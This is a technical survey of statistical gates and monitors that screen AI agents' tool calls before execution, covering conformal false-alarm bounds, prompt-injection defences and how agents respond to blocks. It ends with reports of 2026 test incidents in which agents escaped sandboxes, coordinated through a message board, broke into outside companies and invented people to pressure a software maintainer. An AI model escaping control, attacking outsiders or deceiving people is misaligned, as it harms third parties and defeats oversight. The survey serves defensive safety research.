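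An operator also can't choose the false-alarm rate, which results from the wording of the instructions and can only be learned by measuring it. If the developer used the first stage's probability of answering "yes" as a score and ranked each new call among 10,000 permitted ones, the conformal p-value would bound the false-alarm rate at any chosen level down to 0.01%, as long as the calls were exchangeable. The null hypothesis would be "permitted call", and the result would be a classifier of harm with a certified false-alarm rate.

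### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos et al.) extends the ranking argument from false alarms to other losses, such as harm from actions the gate allowed. It works for any loss between 0 and 1 that can only rise, or only fall, as the threshold rises.

Suppose the gate allows an action if its risk score is at most $\tau$. Let $L_i(\tau)$ be 1 if logged action $i$ is harmful and the gate would allow it, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ labelled actions and a limit of $\alpha$, the gate uses the largest $\tau$ for which

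$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 assumes the worst about the new action. To see why this is enough, imagine that we also knew the new action's loss and chose the largest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ actions stayed within $\alpha$. The real threshold is never higher than this one, because the new loss can't exceed 1. Under exchangeability, all $n+1$ actions have the same expected loss at the imagined threshold, so the new action's expected loss is at most $\alpha$. At a lower threshold it can only be smaller. (With tied scores, the gate has to stay strictly below the first score that would break the limit.)

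The limit's meaning depends on which examples go into the calculation. Suppose the office agent's firm labels 999 proposed actions and finds 30 harmful ones. A 1% limit lets the gate allow nine of them, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. The gate then misses 30% of the harmful actions, although the nine it allows are less than 1% of the 999. If only nine of the 999 had been harmful, the gate could allow every action and still satisfy the limit.

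| Calibration examples | The loss is 1 when the gate | The limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| All proposed actions | allows a harmful action | harmful allowed actions, as a share of all actions |
| Harmful actions only | allows the action | the miss rate |
| Permitted actions only | stops the action | the false-alarm rate, with "permitted" as the null hypothesis |

The last two rows give the same bounds as ranking a new action's score among the scores of attacks or of permitted actions. A 1% limit on misses therefore needs at least 99 harmful examples, which few firms have.

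### A harm budget for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model called the Guardian scores each proposed action before it runs, using the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. If the score exceeds a threshold, a second model explains the risk and chooses whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or abort. The user's goal stays fixed, and the system treats any text on the screen as evidence rather than instructions.

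The first row of the table gives the bound. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as ensuring that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula proves less than that. If the gate executes only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the executed ones could be harmful.

The CORA paper introduces Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. On the harmful tasks, the harm rate was 4.4% with CORA and 3.6% with AutoGLM, an agent with no gate. AutoGLM would therefore have met a 5% harm budget, the level used in the paper's component tests, without a gate. CORA was much better at intervening correctly, with a task-level score of 80% against AutoGLM's 44%. On 20 ordinary navigation tasks, adding CORA to AutoGLM raised the number completed from six to eight, a difference that could easily be chance.

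The harm budget doesn't control false alarms. CORA intervened unnecessarily on 0.4% of the harmless half of Phone-Harm. On another benchmark, MobileRisk, it caught 76% of unsafe cases but flagged 54% of safe ones. A model prompted to act as a critic caught 29% of unsafe cases on MobileRisk and flagged about 10% of safe ones.

The certificate's proof requires exchangeability, but actions within a run depend on each other. Feng and colleagues calibrate on separate blocks to reduce this dependence, but the proof still needs the assumption. The certificate also assumes a fixed mix of apps, which can change. They propose weighting the calibration examples by app, much as *WATCH* weights logged examples. This requires a good estimate of the new mix, and it can't correct for the change if different banking actions become harmful.

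A certificate also depends on how harm is judged. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies the safety of generated text, but it defines risk as one minus a guardrail model's score for "safe", so any kind of harm the guardrail misses doesn't count towards the certified risk.

### Separate limits for the parts of a tool call

A single limit for whole actions can also hide where the harm occurs. An email that the agent reads may properly influence the text of its reply, but it shouldn't change where the agent sends money. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, July 2026) therefore calibrates each kind of argument separately. These kinds, called roles, include targets (such as recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and content.

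An argument is violated if untrusted text changed it against the user's intent. Let $V_r$ be the share of arguments in role $r$ that are both violated and allowed, and let $p_r$ be that role's share of all arguments. A limit of $\alpha$ on the overall average implies only

$$V_r \le \frac{\alpha}{p_r}.$$

Targets made up about 12% of arguments in the tests, so a 1% limit on the overall violation rate could allow violations in about 8% of targets. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, a gate with a 10% overall limit allowed every attacked target, even though its overall violation rate was 2.9%.

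The conformal risk control formula gives each role its own threshold when the roles have separate limits. The score is an argument's similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. For example, a thief's account number that appears only in an email would score high.

Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six language models on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which covers banking, office work, Slack and travel. With a 2% limit, targets that were both violated and allowed stayed at or below 0.3% for all six models. The next table compares the method against using no defence and against a simpler threshold modelled on an earlier system, PACT, which has no certificate.

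| | No defence | PACT-style threshold | Separate certified limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 39.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed if the gate rejects flagged calls | 35.1% | 27.2% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | 35.1% | 32.3% | 25.2% |
| Harmless arguments changed or blocked | 0% | 6.6% | 30.6% |

Few firms would accept a gate that interferes with almost a third of harmless arguments. The problem could be worse for the office agent. Every legitimate new supplier's account number also comes from an email, so the gate can't use the score to distinguish it from a thief's account number.

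The certified method was more reliable when conditions changed. With thresholds frozen, it stayed within the 2% limit in all eight tests on new models or attacks, while the PACT-style threshold did so in 61% of cases on average. Most of this advantage came from separating the roles, since fixed thresholds for each role, without conformal calibration, also stayed within the limit every time. After recalibration on data from the new conditions, the conformal version stayed within the limit 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the fixed version.

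Rare roles remain a problem, as rare tools did for the conformal p-value. The calibration sets contained at most 22 credentials, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with targets and commands, but the pooled limit doesn't certify credentials alone. The limit is also less informative when attacks are rare. Attackers had tampered with at least 85% of targets in the benchmarks, but if they tampered with only one in 1,000, a gate that allows everything would meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues also offer a version that avoids this weakness by limiting the miss rate among attacked arguments.

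Attackers can also evade the score. Its AUROC fell to 0.39, worse than guessing, when the attacker's exact text was removed from the material used for scoring. Recalibration kept violations at or below 0.06%, but only by changing or blocking 84% of harmless arguments. The certificate covers only argument values, so the agent could still choose the wrong tool or repeat a call.

### A robot gate that ranks each proposed action

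The closest match to the missing detector comes from robotics. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents GLOVES, which checks each chunk of ten small movements a robot proposes before the robot makes them. GLOVES computes a conformal p-value for the chunk, using expert demonstrations as the reference distribution. If the p-value is at or below the threshold, GLOVES makes the chunk more like an expert's while keeping it close to the original proposal. Other chunks run unchanged.

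The score comes from a generative model that learned to turn random noise into expert movements. For a camera image $I$ and a chunk $a$, the model gives a velocity $v(a \mid I)$, which approximates the difference between the chunk and the noise that would have produced it. Subtracting the velocity recovers an estimate of that noise, and the score is its squared length:

$$s(a) = \lVert a - v(a \mid I) \rVert^2.$$

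An expert-like chunk should map back to ordinary noise, while an unusual one tends to map back to improbably large noise. This calculation takes 0.36 milliseconds, and a correction takes 150 to 200 milliseconds.

With 500 calibration examples and a threshold of 0.5%, the gate flags a chunk only if its score is one of the two highest when ranked together with the 500 calibration scores. The expected false-alarm rate is 2/501, or 0.4%, and the measured rate was 0.3%. As with the office agent's log, the rate for a particular calibration set could be higher. Even if the 500 examples were independent, about one set in twenty would give a true rate above 0.9%.

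Sun and colleagues tested the gate on three simulated tasks by disturbing known chunks in four ways. The gate caught 76% of the disturbed chunks on average.

| Disturbance | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Random noise added | 100% |
| Whole chunk scaled up or down | 93% |
| Constant offset in one direction | 76% |
| Previous chunk repeated | 34% |

Some of the misses may be harmless, since repeating a movement can be reasonable when the robot is still moving the same way. The gate's main benefit is avoiding unnecessary corrections. Correcting only the flagged chunks instead of every chunk had little effect on average task success, changing it by between −1.7 and +3.9 percentage points.

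The gate meets the first two of the five requirements and some of the others.

| Requirement | GLOVES | What tool calls would need |
|---|---|---|
| Judges one action | Yes, one chunk of ten movements | A score for a tool name and its arguments |
| Judges before execution | Yes | The same |
| Stated false-alarm bound | Yes, for one chunk that is exchangeable with the expert examples | Permitted calls from enough independent runs |
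| No retraining | Partly: the robot's own model stays fixed, but each simulated task needed a new expert model and at least 400 demonstrations | One model that covers many kinds of task |
| Bound survives the agent's behaviour | No | A proof or calibration data that include the gate's own interventions |

The last row matters because the expert demonstrations contain no corrections. After GLOVES changes a chunk, the robot may reach a position that no expert would have reached, and its next chunk is then no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples.

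For tool calls, the score seems the easiest part to replace. A model of permitted calls could assign a probability to each proposed call, and the conformal p-value would work as before. The reference distribution is harder to replace. A robot that places cans in a bin has a narrow range of sensible movements, but an office agent can do its work in many legitimate ways, and a log of 400 runs would contain only some of them.

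By design, GLOVES also leaves the goal out of its score, so that the same expert model can serve robots with different instructions. In one test, the robot has to enter a code on a keypad, and a skilled press of the wrong button would look as expert as a press of the right one. An office gate with this design would let the agent pay the wrong supplier if the payment otherwise looked ordinary. The low detection rate for repeated chunks suggests a similar gap, since paying the same invoice twice also looks ordinary. Catching both errors requires a score that includes the user's request and the earlier actions in the run.

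Tool calls also differ from robot movements in how they can be corrected. A robot can shift its arm by a centimetre, but a small adjustment can't fix a payment to the wrong bank account. The gate would have to restore the correct value from a trusted record, as Rahman and colleagues do for arguments, or escalate the call.

### Predicting what an action would do

A gate has to decide before an action runs, but it could use another model to predict the result. In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this with four language models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In one setup, the agent could request a prediction but was free to ignore it. In another, a gate blocked actions predicted to have dangerous consequences, and the agent had to propose something else.

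The table shows how the blocking gate changed the results compared with no prediction, in percentage points.

| Model | Office work: safety | Office work: task completion | Household tasks: completed safely | Household tasks: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.7 | +0.1 | +12.6 | −3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.1 | −8.4 | −7.1 | −4.5 |
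| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

The gate improved safety with every model on digital tasks, which are closer to the office agent's work, so those results are better than the paper's title suggests. In the simulated household, it increased safe completion for only one of the four models. The gate used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running without predictions on the digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Optional predictions used fewer tokens but did not consistently improve safety.

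The predictions were often poor. Some models had high overall accuracy because most actions are harmless, but they missed many of the risky ones. Several were much worse at detecting risks more than one step ahead. A firm could convert the predicted risk into a conformal p-value with a known false-alarm rate, but the models would still miss risky actions.

Better predictions might not be enough to improve safety, however. Zhao and colleagues also ran proposed actions in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, to learn their immediate effects before deciding. With Qwen, this gave a safety score of 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 from ordinary predictions. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the score by 3.5 points but reduced task completion by 10.5. Inverting the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1 but reduced task completion to 13.7, which suggests that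 an agent can score well on safety partly by completing few tasks.

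## When the agent reacts to the gate

GLOVES, the robot gate, loses its false-alarm bound once it corrects a movement. The office agent's gate can lose its bound the same way when it blocks an action. Blocking is one of four reasons an agent's actions may stop being exchangeable with the log.

### How exchangeability fails

The steps of a run depend on each other. If the office agent confuses two suppliers with similar names at step 3, it may then open the wrong contract, write to the wrong person and prepare the wrong payment. These actions may all get high scores because of that one mistake. Whether the log contains such a run is largely luck, so 999 actions from 40 runs give a much less precise estimate of the right threshold than 999 unrelated actions.

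The mix of tasks also changes. Suppose year-end corrections make up 5% of the logged actions and exceed the gate's threshold 10.5% of the time, while other actions exceed it 0.5% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate is then 1%. If corrections make up 40% of the agent's actions in January, the rate rises to 4.5%, although neither kind of action has changed.

The vendor may update the model. The old version might have paid an invoice in one call, while the new one first looks up the supplier and the purchase order. According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), the standard remedy is to recalibrate on data from the updated agent. Until the firm collects that data, it has no bound for the new version.

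Blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next. If the gate wrongly stops a payment to a new supplier, the agent may try a smaller amount, edit the supplier list or ask a colleague by email to pay. Suppose the gate wrongly stops 1% of first attempts, the agent always retries, and retries resemble the original closely enough that the gate wrongly stops half of them. The false-alarm rate over all proposals is then 1.96%, nearly twice the 1% target.

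A new log can cover a new task mix or a new model, but a log collected without a gate never contains the agent's responses to being blocked. Calibration on benign data also doesn't cover an adversary, who can search for inputs that get a low score.

### The best possible gate for a fixed stream

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out what a gate can guarantee with and without this feedback. The gates in the preprint check for policy violations, not unusual actions, so the null hypothesis is that an action complies.

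Ray first considers rules whose conditions a program can look up. A gate can enforce such a rule perfectly only if every violation becomes certain at some action, such as a transfer that would exceed a daily cap. No gate can enforce "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because it must allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come. Ray also proves that if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can determine for every rule set whether it could ever block anything. Such an algorithm does exist for spending caps, quotas and revoked access, because their counters only rise.

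Other rules depend on a fallible judge, such as a language model that decides whether an email contains personal data. Suppose the judge gives one of three answers, with these frequencies:

| Judge's risk rating | Share of violations | Share of compliant actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Medium | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

The gate should block the ratings with the highest ratio first. If it blocks only "high", it misses 40% of violations and stops 2% of compliant actions. If it also blocks "medium", it misses 10% of violations and stops 20% of compliant actions. To miss only 5% of violations, it also has to block half of the "low" actions at random, and it then stops 60% of compliant actions in total.

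Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that no other rule based on the same ratings does better. Ray applies this result to any information a gate might use, as long as the gate's decisions don't affect what comes next. A second judge or more context can improve the best possible trade-off, but won't necessarily improve a particular judge, because a fixed prompt may work worse with more context.

Misses also accumulate over a run. If each proposal independently has a 1% chance of being a violation and the gate misses 10% of violations, a 50-step run has a 4.9% chance of including at least one violation that the gate allows.

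### A certificate on misses

Ray's certificate applies conformal risk control to violations. Let $H$ be the number of steps in a run and $\delta$ the limit on the chance that any violation gets through. The gate allots $\delta/H$ to each step. Given $n$ labelled violations, it blocks every action that scores at least as high as the $k$-th lowest of their scores, where

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H} \right\rfloor.$$

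If $k$ is zero, the gate blocks everything. With a 5% limit and 50-step runs, the office agent's gate may miss only 0.1% of violations at each step, so the firm needs at least 999 examples before the gate can allow anything.

Calibrating on whole runs needs far less data. The firm records the lowest score of any violation in each run and treats that as one example, so it no longer has to divide the limit by 50. Nineteen labelled runs are then enough for a 5% limit, but the calibration runs must be exchangeable with the runs where the gate will be used.

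The certificate holds even if the steps within a run depend on each other, but it requires violations in deployment, including those the agent proposes after a block, to resemble those in the calibration set. It doesn't limit false alarms, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it.

### Two agents that look the same until a block

Ray proves with a small example that data from ungated runs can't show how a gated agent will perform. Two agents each make two proposals per run, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. The numbers here are illustrative.

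| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | harmful in 10% of runs | harmful in 10% of runs |
| Second proposal, if the gate allowed the first | harmless | harmless |
| Second proposal, if the gate blocked the first | harmless | harmful in 30% of runs |

To rule out all harm, the gate has to block every first proposal from either agent, which stops 0.9 harmless actions per run on average. It can then allow agent A's second proposal but has to block agent B's, which brings the average for B to 1.6. Without a gate, both agents produce identical logs and judge scores, so no calculation from those alone can give the correct number of harmless actions blocked for both agents.

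The proof assumes a useless judge and requires zero harm. It shows that ungated data can't settle the question in general, but it doesn't show that real agents behave like agent B. It also applies only to data collected without interventions. A firm that blocked some first proposals in a test environment would soon learn which agent it had.

If the firm knew exactly how the agent responds to blocks, it could compute the best gate by linear programming. In Ray's example, the first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time. It is a violation with probability 80% if its score is high and 20% if its score is low. After a block, the agent makes a second proposal, whose score never varies. This second proposal is a violation with probability 60% if the first score was high and 2% if it was low.

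With a 5% limit on unsafe runs, the best gate that remembers the first score wrongly blocks 0.55 actions per run. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number wrongly blocks 0.86, and the best gate with a single threshold for all steps, like an ordinary conformal gate, wrongly blocks 1.14. But Ray doesn't estimate such a model for a real agent, which could respond to a block in far more ways.

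### Ray's experiments

Twenty-three judges scored 97 ordinary user requests from AgentDojo and 35 goals of planted instructions. With a 5% limit on missed violations, every calibrated threshold blocked everything. This result mostly reflects the small dataset, because each calibration half contained only 17 or 18 violations and a 5% limit needs at least 19. At a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests.

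A judge that better separates compliant from non-compliant calls can meet the certificate while blocking far fewer compliant ones. On 60 hand-written tool calls, a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B wrongly blocked only 3% of compliant calls at the same 10% limit.

Another test used 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one request came from the user and the other from an untrusted document. The 7B judge gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure for a 3B judge was 56%, little better than chance, and a 0.5B judge gave both calls the same score in every pair. A gate therefore needs the source of the request as an input, but small judges may make little use of it.

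These tests involved no running agent. For the closed-loop test, Ray ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent 949 times per condition on AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions. A judge scored every call before it ran, and the gate used fixed thresholds rather than certified ones.

| | No gate | 3B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

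The 3B judge succeeded, but it blocked a very large share of calls. In the 560 office-work runs, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B judge's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant. Gemma-2-9B did no better at three high thresholds. On banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9.

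Ray then repeated the 389 runs in the three groups of tasks where attacks could succeed, and compared outcomes task by task. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to blocks that made the agent take a different path.

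Some of these attacks may be due to chance. The same 389 tasks had produced 45 successful attacks in the first ungated round and 38 in the second, so at least seven tasks ended differently with no gate involved. That variation is enough to account for the 5 attacks with the 3B judge. The 22 with the 7B judge are harder to attribute to chance, but Ray doesn't report how often two ungated runs of the same task end differently. Agents do respond to blocks, since Claude Code's auto mode instructs them to find another way, but the experiment doesn't establish how much those responses change a gate's error rates.

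### A monitor that shares its data with the system it watches

Feedback can also invalidate a monitor of the whole stream. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports on forecasting systems that learn after deployment. A fixed model predicts the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use, and an adapter corrects the forecasts as the true values arrive. A conformal test martingale monitors the adapter's errors, and an alarm triggers a protective reset.

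Forecasts made at consecutive steps share 95 of their 96 target values, so consecutive scores are nearly the same. The researchers isolated this effect in 60 artificial series with no harmful change and a 5% lifetime limit on false alarms. The martingale raised an alarm in 2 or 3 series when every score used fresh data, which is about what the limit allows, but in 58 or 59 when the scores shared data.

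On real data, it raised an alarm in all 180 runs, although exchangeable scores would trigger at most 9 alarms on average. The scores weren't exchangeable, so these alarms don't contradict Ville's inequality, but they are useless as warnings of harm. The fixed models' errors also set off the alarm in all 45 of their runs, so learning was not the only cause.

The reset then made the complete system's errors grow out of control in some runs. This happened in 60 of the 450 runs in which true values arrived immediately, compared with one after the researchers removed the reset. After a brief disturbance in the weather data, it happened in every repetition with two of the three forecasting models. The adapter also kept its monitor from detecting lasting changes. In one test, a detector flagged such a change in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the fixed model's errors, and in none when it monitored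 the adapter's.

Using only every 96th score restores the guarantee when the scoring rule is fixed and the underlying noise is independent. Doing this with a learning adapter reduced the number of alarms, but no proof covers that case.

Han and colleagues did not study agents, but an action gate can create the same overlap. If each score summarises the office agent's last 20 actions, consecutive scores share 19 of them. Spacing out the scores would not solve this, because every payment needs a decision. A firm that adds all allowed actions to its log also risks hiding a lasting change, as the adapter did.

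### Repairs and what they leave open

No single repair covers all four failures.

| Repair | Dependent steps | New task mix | Updated model | Response to a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per run | yes | no | no | only up to the first block |
| A threshold for each step number | yes, for one step at a time | no | no | only up to the first block |
| Weighting the log | no | yes, with accurate weights | sometimes | not from an ungated log |
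| A bound that grows with the shift | only if the effect is small | only if the shift is small | only if the shift is small | probably too loose |
| Testing on gated runs | yes, if each run counts once | no | no | yes, for the gate tested |

E-valuator takes one score per run, which handles dependence between steps and gives a limit that holds up to the first alarm. The firm could keep this limit by stopping at that alarm or handing the run to a person. This would also remove the difference between Ray's two agents, since neither would make a second proposal. But each false alarm would then end the agent's run instead of causing one retry.

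Setting a separate threshold for each step number, as one version of FIPER does, lets false alarms accumulate over the run. To keep the total false alarm rate over 50 steps at 5%, the firm must limit each step to 0.1%, which requires 999 runs that reach that step. Step numbers also suit office work poorly, because the agent may be reading mail at step 12 of one run and paying a supplier at step 12 of another.

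**Weighting.** If the firm knows how its mix of actions has changed, it can weight the logged actions as *WATCH* does, with $w$ equal to how much more common an action's kind is now than in the log. The p-value becomes

$$p = \frac{w_{n+1} + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s_{n+1}} w_i}{w_{n+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

In the January example, year-end corrections get a weight of 40/5 = 8 and other actions get 60/95, or about 0.63. With exact weights, the false-alarm rate is again at most 1%. But the smallest p-value a correction can get is about 0.8%, and a single logged correction with an equal or higher score raises the p-value to 1.6%. The gate can therefore stop a correction only if that correction scores higher than every correction in the log. If a kind of action never occurs in the log, its weight is infinite and its p-value is 1. A gate that weights by kind of action would therefore let every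 new kind through.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested weighting on predictions of what a robot arm's camera would record next. Their prediction sets were designed to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. After the researchers made large movements much more common, the share fell to 55.0%, and weights estimated from data restored it to 90.9%. With those weights, the 500 calibration examples carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at five preserved more of the information but lowered the share to 83.8%.

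Errors in the weights add directly to the error limit. In this experiment they added at most 0.9 percentage points, which matters little for a 10% limit but would nearly double a 1% limit. The test was favourable because the shift followed a simple formula that the estimation method could represent exactly.

When a change in the agent causes the shift, the correct weight is the product of two ratios:

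$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The first ratio compares how often the old and new agents reach situation $s$, and the second compares how likely they are to choose action $a$ there. After the gate blocks an action, the situation includes a denial. A log recorded without the gate contains no such situations, so the first ratio has no finite value and no weighting of that log can help. Weighting whole runs is also fragile because the ratios multiply. If the new agent is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 steps, the run's weight is about 9,100.

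**Limiting the agent's change.** *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) restricts how far an updated agent can depart from an older version whose risk the operator accepts. The method caps the new version's probability of each action at $\beta$ times the old version's probability, then rescales the result. It uses weighted data from earlier versions to find the largest $\beta$ that keeps the estimated risk within the limit.

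In a sequence-design test, more than 80% of the unrestricted model's proposals eventually broke the constraints, while the method kept the rate under control. The method could help a firm introduce a new model gradually, but it limits harm rather than false alarms. It also needs the action probabilities of both versions, which vendors of closed models may not provide, and it assumes that the situations the agent faces stay the same. The guarantee holds only on average and includes an extra term for how much $\beta$ depends on any one example.

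**Bounds that grow with the shift.** Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow any departure from exchangeability and calculate how much it can cost. Let $Z$ be the sequence of logged actions followed by the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new action and logged action $i$ swapped. The false-alarm rate can exceed its limit by at most

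$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Here $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The weights lie between 0 and 1, and the firm must fix them in advance. If nothing has shifted, every distance is zero and the original limit holds.

Small changes in the distribution of actions can raise the bound well above a strict limit. If the actions are independent, but each logged action's distribution differs from today's by a distance of 2%, a 1% limit becomes about 5%. The firm can give older actions less weight, for instance 0.5% less for each step back in time. A log of 999 actions then counts as about 198, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The distances can also be measured between the distributions of scores alone, which makes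 them smaller when a change doesn't affect the scores. But the firm doesn't know these distances, and after a block they could be close to 100%, which would make the bound useless.

Adaptive conformal inference needs none of these assumptions, but it limits only the long-run average.

**Gated runs.** The firm could collect its log with the gate switched on, so that the log includes the agent's responses to blocks. But a threshold calculated from this log would usually differ from the one in use, and changing the threshold would change the agent's behaviour again. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this problem for automatic controllers by adding a margin to each new threshold, large enough to cover the greatest change in scores that the update could cause. This works when the designer can calculate that change from the controller's equations.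 A language model has no comparable equations, and a single block could move the score of its next action from one end of the scale to the other.

Other methods recalibrate repeatedly. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) does this for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, and proves a limit on risk throughout the process. Its experiments concern credit default, not agents. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that eventually reaches a stable distribution if each update has a smaller effect than the last, but doesn't guarantee the error rate after each update.

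A firm can also avoid this circularity by testing a fixed threshold instead of calculating one from the gated log. It runs the gated agent on independent tasks and has reviewers count the runs with a false alarm. If 59 ordinary runs pass without one, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such runs would have a false alarm, whatever the agent does after a block. A gate with a true rate of 2% would pass this test only 30% of the time, so a larger test that tolerates a few false alarms would be more practical. If the firm tries three thresholds, it has to divide the 5% chance of error among them, and each then needs 80 clean runs. The result applies only to the tested combination of gate, model and task mix, so the firm has to repeat the test after every model update.

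## Whether runtime governance needs such a detector

Testing a gate on whole runs, and repeating the test after every model update, is a lot of work for one error rate. The case for doing it rests on four premises:

1. Some agent actions do harm that nobody can undo.
2. People can't review every action.
3. Rules cover only what somebody foresaw.
4. Operators ignore or switch off an alarm if they don't know its false-alarm rate, and auditors can't check it.

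If all of these are true, governance seems to need a detector that judges each action before it runs, catches harm nobody foresaw and has a stated error rate. Some evidence comes from three organisations that disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents in their tests had attacked outsiders without being instructed to.

### The incidents of summer 2026

All three cases came from tests of how well models can break into computer systems. At least two of the testers had switched off some safeguards, so the cases don't show how often an office agent would do anything similar.

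In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation blocked direct internet access but let agents install software through a shared package server, and the agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board on the package server. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their assigned tasks.

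Whether this behaviour was unusual depends on the past traffic it is compared with. Agents had been posting messages on the package server since 12 May and using it to reach outside computers since 26 May. A detector calibrated on June's traffic would have classed both as ordinary unless someone had first removed this activity from the log. The commands that agents ran on Hugging Face's own servers on 11 July were new and would probably have stood out.

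The alarms came early enough for staff to act. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. An alert on 5 July led to the discovery that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the known holes and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

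The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools. On 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, staff received an alert about traffic through Tor, an anonymity network, and stopped all runs within an hour.

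Creating an account and proposing a code change are routine on GitHub but would be unusual in a log of hacking exercises. A rule that allowed downloads and blocked posts would have prevented the most harmful actions. Blocking by site address might not have been enough, because GitHub is also a common source of tools.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model gained access to an outside organisation's systems on three occasions. The company found the cases when it later reviewed transcripts, and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest to April. The models were trying to find a hidden piece of data on another machine, and they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The exercise called for this behaviour, so only the target was wrong. *Anthropic's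 Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the test environment had an unintended internet connection.

| Tester | Was the decisive action unusual? | Could an alarm have come in time? | Would a network or permission rule have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The message board was not, by July; the intrusion was | Yes: alerts came 14 and 6 days earlier | The existing rule failed; removing the shared server would probably have worked |
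| AISI | Yes, for a hacking exercise | Probably, with monitoring built for the test | Yes, if it allowed downloads but not posts |
| Anthropic | Only in its target | Only if the detector's score included the target | Yes, a working internet block |

### How well the premises hold

Irreversible harm and the shortage of reviewers justify a detector only if the actions that can do such harm are also too numerous for people to review. Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls per minute, far more than a person can check, but many calls only read information. Suppose ten of the office agent's 200 daily actions are payments or emails to outside addresses. At 30 seconds each, a person could review them in five minutes. At the same rate, a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have 500 to review. That would take just over four hours, which is feasible, but people tend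 to stop reading approval requests when they are this repetitive.

A firm can also make more actions reversible. If the bank holds every transfer for an hour, a detector that requires data on an action's result, or on several later actions, may still raise an alarm in time to stop the transfer.

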